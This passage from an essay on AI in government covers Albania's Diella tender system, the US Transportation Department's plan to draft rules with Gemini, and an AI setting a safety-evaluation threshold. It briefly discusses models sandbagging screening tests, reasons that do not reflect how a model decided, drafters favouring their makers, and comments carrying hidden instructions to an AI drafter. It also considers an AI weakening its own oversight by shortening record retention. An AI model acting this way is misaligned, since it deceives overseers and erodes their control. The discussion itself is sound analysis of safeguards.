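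### Reasons, authors and second looks

Even an incorruptible evaluator can lack legitimacy. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" to mean acceptance and identifies three problems. Diella raises each in a somewhat different way.

#### Decisions without understandable reasons

Abiri distinguishes two sources of opacity. A model can be too complex to understand, or a company can keep the model's workings secret. Diella has run on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so it may be opaque for both reasons.

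*30th Anniversary of Public Procurement in Albania Marks Reflection on Achievements* reports that Rama answered, at a procurement anniversary event, that any interested party would be able to audit the system at every step. But a log might show only that the system opened Company B's proposal at 10:04, compared it with criterion 4 and recorded 97%. Company A needs to know what in B's proposal earned the rating and what its own lacked, in terms it could dispute.

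Where a full explanation isn't feasible, Abiri suggests publishing stable principles for the whole system and sending short letters of reasons when a decision has serious consequences. Procurement suits this better than most government work, because the criteria already exist in writing and the losers are companies with staff who can read them. However, a language model may write a fluent letter that doesn't match how it reached the score. A reviewer can test this by correcting the bid's stated fault and checking whether the score rises.

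#### Power without a recognised author

Abiri's second problem mainly concerns private companies, such as social media platforms that set rules for public speech. Meta created an Oversight Board that reviews its moderation decisions much as a court would. In Abiri's account, the board can make those decisions less arbitrary but can't explain why Meta should have such power over public speech.

Diella looks better by this standard. Parliament wrote the procurement law, and an elected majority approved the cabinet. The difficulty lies in turning the law's general criteria into instructions that produce a number. Experts drafted the 450 pages of specifications, the World Bank reviewed them, and an American company trained the model. A bidder who thinks the system undervalues small firms would not easily find out which of the three made that choice.

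Abiri proposes adopting such rules in a forum that people already recognise, for example by statute or agency regulation, with published reasons and a way to petition for changes. Rules for scoring bids would then have to pass the usual procedural tests for delegated rule-making. This would take longer than letting technicians adjust a prompt, but the road contract shows why some delay is worthwhile.

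#### Administration without real reconsideration

The third problem is that automation can weaken the procedures that make administration lawful, such as giving reasons, keeping records and reviewing complaints. The French AI researcher and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia told Arab News that people might come to treat a machine as perfect and feel unable to go against its decisions. Rama's plan formally avoids this, since anyone who objects could have the whole process reviewed by hand.

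That review may not be a real check if reviewers defer to the software's score or get out of practice, as people who approve agents' actions may. It must also finish before the winner has done much of the work, and companies must be able to request it safely, which the alleged kidnapping was meant to prevent.

Abiri also wants remedies to correct both the rules and the outcome. This matters more for software than for a human evaluator. If a hidden instruction decided 400 tenders and only one losing bidder appealed, redoing that one decision would leave the other 399 wrong. The reviewers would need the power to rerun every tender that the same version of the software had evaluated.

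Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an institution adopts the forms of law without its constraints. The Diella case shows some signs of this. The government gave the system an office, a title and a speech in parliament before writing a specification for the work. But the tender system isn't finished, and the rules for reviewing it could still be strong.

### Whether people accept AI judges

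There is little evidence about how people respond to AI ministers, but researchers have studied AI judges and other automated decision-makers, mostly by asking people to react to written scenarios. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with a total of 1,822 participants. Participants recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to take a case to one. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low for emotionally complex cases. It was higher for technical cases, which a dispute over a road contract more closely resembles.

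Other results are more favourable to AI. Araujo, Helberger and colleagues (*In AI we trust?*, 2020) gave scenarios to 958 Dutch adults, who often rated automated decisions in areas such as health and justice as highly as those of human experts, or higher. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, 2022) found that people considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. In some versions, people thought an AI court was no less fair than a human one.

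The evidence on appeals is less direct. *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred prompt human review in which they could take part, and rated human review with participation as the fairest. This supports Rama's promise of manual review. But the study only compared kinds of review with one another, so it doesn't show how far a right of appeal would close the gap between an AI judge and a human one.

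All four studies predate today's models, and people who imagine losing a case may react differently from a company that has just lost a €2 million contract. In an experiment on Diella itself, researchers could tell real bidders whether they had won or lost, vary whether a person or software evaluated the bids, and offer some bidders a human appeal. Comparing the losing bidders' reactions would be most informative, because winners rarely complain about procedure.

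### Why acceptance does not make authority rightful

If such an experiment found that most Albanian companies accepted Diella's decisions, that would be useful to the government, since companies that accept the process are more likely to bid and less likely to sue. But their acceptance would not show that Diella, or whoever configures it, had a right to decide.

One reason is that acceptance can come from features that have little to do with that right. Abiri cites an experiment by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) in which legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China, even when the policy was censorship of online speech. A cabinet title and a courteous avatar might similarly make a flawed tender system more acceptable.

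People may also accept a system because they are wrong about it. A bidder who accepts Diella because he believes nobody can influence it would lose that reason if he learned that a technician can. Acceptance that would disappear if people knew the facts is a weak basis for authority.

The legitimacy of Diella's authority depends on whether the constitution allows the arrangement, whether the people who write its instructions have the power to do so, and whether a company can get an unlawful decision overturned. A company that makes the best bid for a road contract under the published rules has a claim to that contract, even if every other company would be content with a different result.

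## AI drafting of regulations and the tests of administrative law

Albania's government wanted Diella to apply rules that people had written, but the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to have AI write the rules, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026. DOT staff would use a version of Google's Gemini to draft federal regulations. The department's regulations cover the safety of aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic cargo.

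### The Transportation Department's plan

More than 100 DOT employees attended a demonstration of Gemini in December 2025. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and entered some keywords. Gemini produced something like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a rule it intends to make, but one employee noticed that the text of the rule itself seemed to be missing. According to another, the presenter described most of what goes into the explanatory preambles to regulations as "word salad".

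At a meeting in January, DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, though complex rules can take months or years. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting.

Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try such tools, but that they should be treated with a lot of scepticism. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the change of president, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to check the drafts.

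ProPublica based its report on department records and interviews with six employees, and DOT did not respond to its questions. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. There still seems to be no public record of which rules, if any, Gemini has drafted.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has since issued a general AI policy dated 26 August, although its effective date is still listed as "JULY XX, 2026". The policy requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate the results when staff use AI for a final action document. That is a higher standard than the proofreading some employees expected after the demonstration, but the policy doesn't specify what a review involves or how long it should take.

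Other agencies are trying similar tools. The Treasury has reported a tool that can draft regulatory documents and identify regulations to repeal, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

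### Overseeing experts who know more

The principal-agent problem also arises when a legislature, as the principal, delegates to an agency. Congress can tell an aviation agency to keep flying safe, but few of its members know how often an airline should inspect a turbine blade. Congress created the agency because it lacked that knowledge, and the same lack makes it hard to tell whether the agency chose a sensible interval or did the airlines a favour. Officials may come to favour the industry they regulate, or may prefer whatever is easiest for their own office.

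Administrative law, which governs how agencies use their powers, deals with this problem partly through procedure. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) suggests using administrative law as a guide to what people can safely hand over to AI. The paper is about AI systems that help govern AI, but its lessons apply just as well to a system that drafts rules on railway brakes.

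Congress delegates rulemaking to DOT, and DOT then delegates drafting to Gemini. An experienced rule writer can correct a poor draft about brakes. But as models improve and experienced staff leave, the remaining rule writers may be less expert than the model, much as Congress is less expert than the agency.

### What the legal checks would require of an AI drafter

Since 1928, the US Supreme Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In the case that established this, Congress had let the president change tariffs, but only to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. A court can compare the agency's decision with such a principle, although judges have accepted very vague ones. An AI drafter would need an instruction that states the aim, the limits and what to do when aims conflict. The keywords given to Gemini at DOT's demonstration included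 none of these, so Gemini had to supply the policy as well as the wording.

Congress has to explicitly grant agencies the power to decide questions of great importance, which stops them from finding large powers in old, vague laws. In 2022, the Supreme Court held that a general power to regulate air pollution did not let the Environmental Protection Agency make the electricity industry shift away from coal. Caputo suggests that decisions about critical risk thresholds for AI and the military use of autonomous AI might similarly need to stay with people, or at least under their close instruction. An AI drafter at DOT could estimate that a new brake would save 12 lives a year and cost $300 million, but it would have to leave people to decide whether to require the brake.

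An agency must also give its reasons when it decides. A court can uphold the decision only on those grounds, so the agency's lawyers can't defend it later with new ones. An agency that uses AI to draft a rule therefore needs to save the instructions, the evidence, the rejected options and the exact version of the model before anyone objects to the rule.

Before most rules become final, the agency publishes a proposal and answers the important comments on it. In 1977, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a food-safety rule on smoked fish, partly because officials had ignored a warning that the required heating would make smoked whitefish unsellable. Fish processors knew about this problem, apparently unlike the officials. An AI drafter would have to answer such a comment on its merits. If software only sorts 100,000 comments by theme, officials could miss the one from someone with that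 practical knowledge. A commenter might also hide instructions to the AI drafter in a comment, which would be pointless with a human reader.

Finally, a court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the early 1980s, DOT's road-safety agency, NHTSA, scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal in 1983 because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The judges did not need engineering expertise to see that this obvious option was missing. Judges could spot a similar gap in an AI drafter's work if the record listed the options it had considered.

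### Why a court may not know that AI wrote the rule

This kind of review can catch bad drafting. In August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) temporarily blocked a new policy on grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Cooper found that the health department had failed to justify its criteria. He also noted that its documents cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Of seven articles, two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026).

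The policy would have been vulnerable whoever wrote it, because unexplained criteria and missing studies are flaws in human work too. But an invented citation is easy to find. Better models will probably invent fewer, and a judge will then have less reason to suspect that a weak argument came from a machine.

In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, the lawyer Ascher (2026) argues that an agency may break the law by rubber-stamping an AI draft, even if the draft contains no mistakes. The agency has a duty to consider the evidence and the comments, and proofreading the draft may not fulfil that duty. Ascher admits that no court has tested the argument.

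To make that argument, a challenger has to know that AI drafted the rule. Agencies do not disclose this for particular rules, as Dooling notes in the abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Courts also presume that officials did their work properly. Dooling thinks this presumption was easier to accept when people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. Undisclosed AI drafting leaves the public with what Abiri, in discussing AI and legitimacy, calls power without a recognised author.

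An agency could disclose its use of AI with little effort by adding a paragraph to each proposal that names the model, describes what it did and identifies the official who checked its work. Agencies may resist because the paragraph would make lawsuits more likely, but an agency that had reviewed the draft properly would have a good defense.

### An AI that sets a safety threshold

One of Caputo's examples is the threshold at which an AI model must undergo a full safety evaluation. Setting this threshold requires knowing what models can do, how people might misuse them, and how risks differ between fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Caputo thinks it could be reasonable to delegate much of this work to AI, with clear guidance and a fixed procedure, though an accountable person might still need to accept or reject the result.

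Suppose a regulator has a cheap screening test that gives every new model a score from 0 to 100. A full evaluation takes experts several weeks and costs $500,000. The commissioner in charge gives an AI drafter this instruction:

> Propose a threshold for the screening score. A model that scores at or above it must undergo a full evaluation before release. Choose from 30, 40, 50 and 60. No more than 5% of dangerous models may score below the threshold. Among the thresholds that meet this limit, choose the one that sends the fewest models to full evaluation. Do not change the regulator's definition of a dangerous model. If the evidence supports none of the four thresholds, say so. Refer to the commissioner any choice about who should bear a cost or a risk.

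The commissioner has already decided what counts as dangerous and how many dangerous models may be missed, which are the most important decisions. The drafter's job is to find the score that fits those decisions.

Its record would include the instruction, the model version, every source it used and the results for all four scores. Suppose the regulator has data on 300 fully evaluated models, and the evaluations found 60 of them dangerous.

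| Threshold | Models sent to full evaluation | Dangerous models missed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 180 | 0 |
| 40 | 120 | 0 |
| 50 | 90 | 3 |
| 60 | 65 | 9 |

A threshold of 50 misses 3 of the 60 dangerous models, or exactly 5%, but with so few models the true miss rate could be as high as about 12%. A threshold of 40 misses none, so its true miss rate is probably below 5%. The drafter should choose 50 if the limit applies to the observed rate, and 40 if the evidence must rule out a true rate above the limit.

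The instruction doesn't settle this. Choosing 50 would save developers 30 evaluations, or $15 million, while 40 would give the public more protection. The choice decides who bears the uncertainty, so it is more than a statistical question, and the drafter should refer it to the commissioner. A drafter that picked one reading itself could make policy without anyone noticing. Such choices are probably the hardest part of limiting what an AI drafter may decide, since an instruction can't list them all in advance.

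Suppose the commissioner prefers the stricter reading and publishes a proposed threshold of 40. The drafter would then have to prepare answers to comments like these:

- A security researcher writes that a model might deliberately do badly on the screening test. The drafter proposes a full evaluation for one in ten of the models that score below 40, chosen at random.
- A virologist notices that 57 of the 60 dangerous models were dangerous because of hacking and only 3 because of biology. The drafter has to concede the point. Catching 3 out of 3 is compatible with missing more than half of such models in future.
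- A small company says that an evaluation would cost more than its whole product, which only transcribes speech. The drafter has no authority to grant exemptions, so it estimates how many companies are in this position and passes the question on.
- Some 20,000 nearly identical messages claim that the threshold will drive developers abroad. The drafter reports the number and answers the argument once.

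The commissioner might keep the threshold at 40, accept the random checks, require a full evaluation of every model with advanced training in biology until there is more data, and refuse the exemption. She should write the reasons for these choices herself, so that a court could compare them with the record and a legislative committee could ask her about them.

None of this works if the rule is secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy for information about a framework the White House could use to review advanced models. Outside experts, such as virologists, could not point out gaps in that framework before publication, whoever drafted it.

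### Reasons that did not drive the decision

Officials sometimes give reasons that are not their real ones. In 2019, the Supreme Court considered a plan to add a citizenship question to the US census. The commerce secretary had said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights, but the records showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Court found that the official reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back.

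AI makes such reasons much easier to produce. An official who has already decided to repeal a rule can ask a model for the justification, and models tend to accept the premises of a request, as Ascher notes. Staff who write a preamble themselves may discover halfway through that the evidence doesn't support the rule, which is a large part of the value of having to write one. A preamble produced in 20 minutes doesn't show that anyone had the chance to discover this.

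The reasons the drafter gives may also be misleading. It might propose a threshold of 40 because similar documents in its training data used that figure, then justify it with a fluent paragraph about statistical confidence. The argument could be sound and still not explain why the drafter chose 40. This matters because the drafter may propose 40 again in a later decision where the statistics support a different number.

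In 2025, Caputo hoped that AI would do better than officials here, but that hope looks weaker now. Researchers can't observe a commerce secretary's thoughts, but they can study a model's internal workings and read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Caputo suggests that this could provide "a more complete guarantee of legitimacy" than people get from human agencies. In December 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the visible reasoning of the most advanced models is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Methods for reading a model's internal workings can't yet make up for this.

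The regulator can also change one fact and run the drafter again, as an auditor could with Diella. If the data showed that 50 would miss no models, rather than three, a drafter that actually relied on the statistics would switch from 40 to 50. A few hundred such runs would take less time than one hearing, but they can't prove that the reasons are complete, because nobody will think of every fact to change.

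The test also requires the original instructions and documents. Under DOT's policy, prompts and outputs are deleted after seven days, but lawsuits over a rule typically come months or years after the drafting. Staff must move official records to an archive before they are deleted, so a prompt such as "find reasons to repeal this rule" may survive only if staff treat it as an official record.

Contracts can be another obstacle. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, argues that the standard rules for buying commercial products don't let agencies compel a supplier to disclose its training data or audit logs, and concludes that an agency that buys a model under those rules generally can't meet its legal duties in rulemaking. That may be too pessimistic, since an agency can keep its own prompts and rerun the model without seeing the training data, provided its contract keeps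 the old version available.

### AI systems that help write the rules for AI

When AI drafts rules about AI, the drafter or its maker may have something to gain from the result. Caputo thinks everyone working on AI governance probably already uses chatbots for research and editing, so AI has some influence on these rules now. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects a much larger role for AI agents, which would write, interpret and enforce law, including the rules that govern them. He calls this process, in which people and AI agents reshape the law together, "legal coevolution".

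DOT could face an early version of this problem. Google and Waymo both belong to Alphabet, and NHTSA handles recalls of Waymo's cars. If DOT staff used Gemini to draft a rule on driverless cars, one Alphabet product would be helping to write the rules for another. There is no sign that this has happened or that Gemini would favour Waymo. Still, an agency would be unlikely to let a Waymo employee write the first draft of such a rule without disclosing it.

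In the threshold example, suppose the company that made the drafter is about to release a model that scores 45. A threshold of 40 would send that model to a full evaluation, and a threshold of 50 would not. The drafter could help its maker without lying, by adopting the looser but defensible reading of the 5% limit and supporting it with accurate figures. The bias need not be deliberate, since tests of AI judges have found that many favour work by related models.

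Companies have long helped to write the rules that govern them. Dooling mentions that outside interests sometimes supply regulatory language, usually without the public knowing. But officials do know, and can discount what a lobbyist sends them. An official who asks a chatbot for help is less likely to think of the answer as a submission from the company that built the chatbot.

The usual legal remedy is to have a person check and sign the work. DOT's policy takes this approach, and so does a federal appeals court that now requires human review of every filing that uses AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). Human review suits court filings well because a lawyer can look up each case the AI cited and see whether it exists and what the judges decided. It is less suited to setting a threshold for a safety evaluation, because a reviewer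 can't look up the right value.

A signature makes someone answerable when a rule goes wrong, but it is less reliable for catching errors, because people who approve a lot of AI work tend to stop checking it. DOT's timetable would make this worse. At 20 minutes a draft, one employee could produce 24 drafts in a working day. If a lawyer and an engineer together needed a week to check each draft, that day's drafts would take them almost six months.

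Even a careful official can judge only what the AI drafter shows her. She can reject a threshold of 50, but she may never learn that the drafter left out a better screening test. If she asks another AI system for a second opinion, it may well overlook the same test. Rules about AI therefore need other safeguards in addition to human sign-off.

The regulator could make it stronger by giving the same instruction to AI drafters from two competing companies and having people examine every point on which the drafts differ. It could also ask outside experts to suggest options before they see the draft. It should not let an AI drafter work on the rules that determine who must approve the drafter's work, which records it has to keep and who can switch it off. A drafter that helped write those rules could weaken every other check on it, perhaps through a change as routine as shortening the period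 for keeping records.

These measures take time, and delay has drawbacks too. Caputo warns that overseers who intervene too much lose the benefits of delegating to experts. If a regulator working without AI took two years to set a threshold, the models it had studied would be long out of date. For evaluation thresholds, a reasonable compromise is to let AI do the analysis quickly, leave the definitions and limits to people, and have each threshold expire after six months. To renew it, the commissioner would have to review the random checks from those months and count the dangerous models that had scored below 40.
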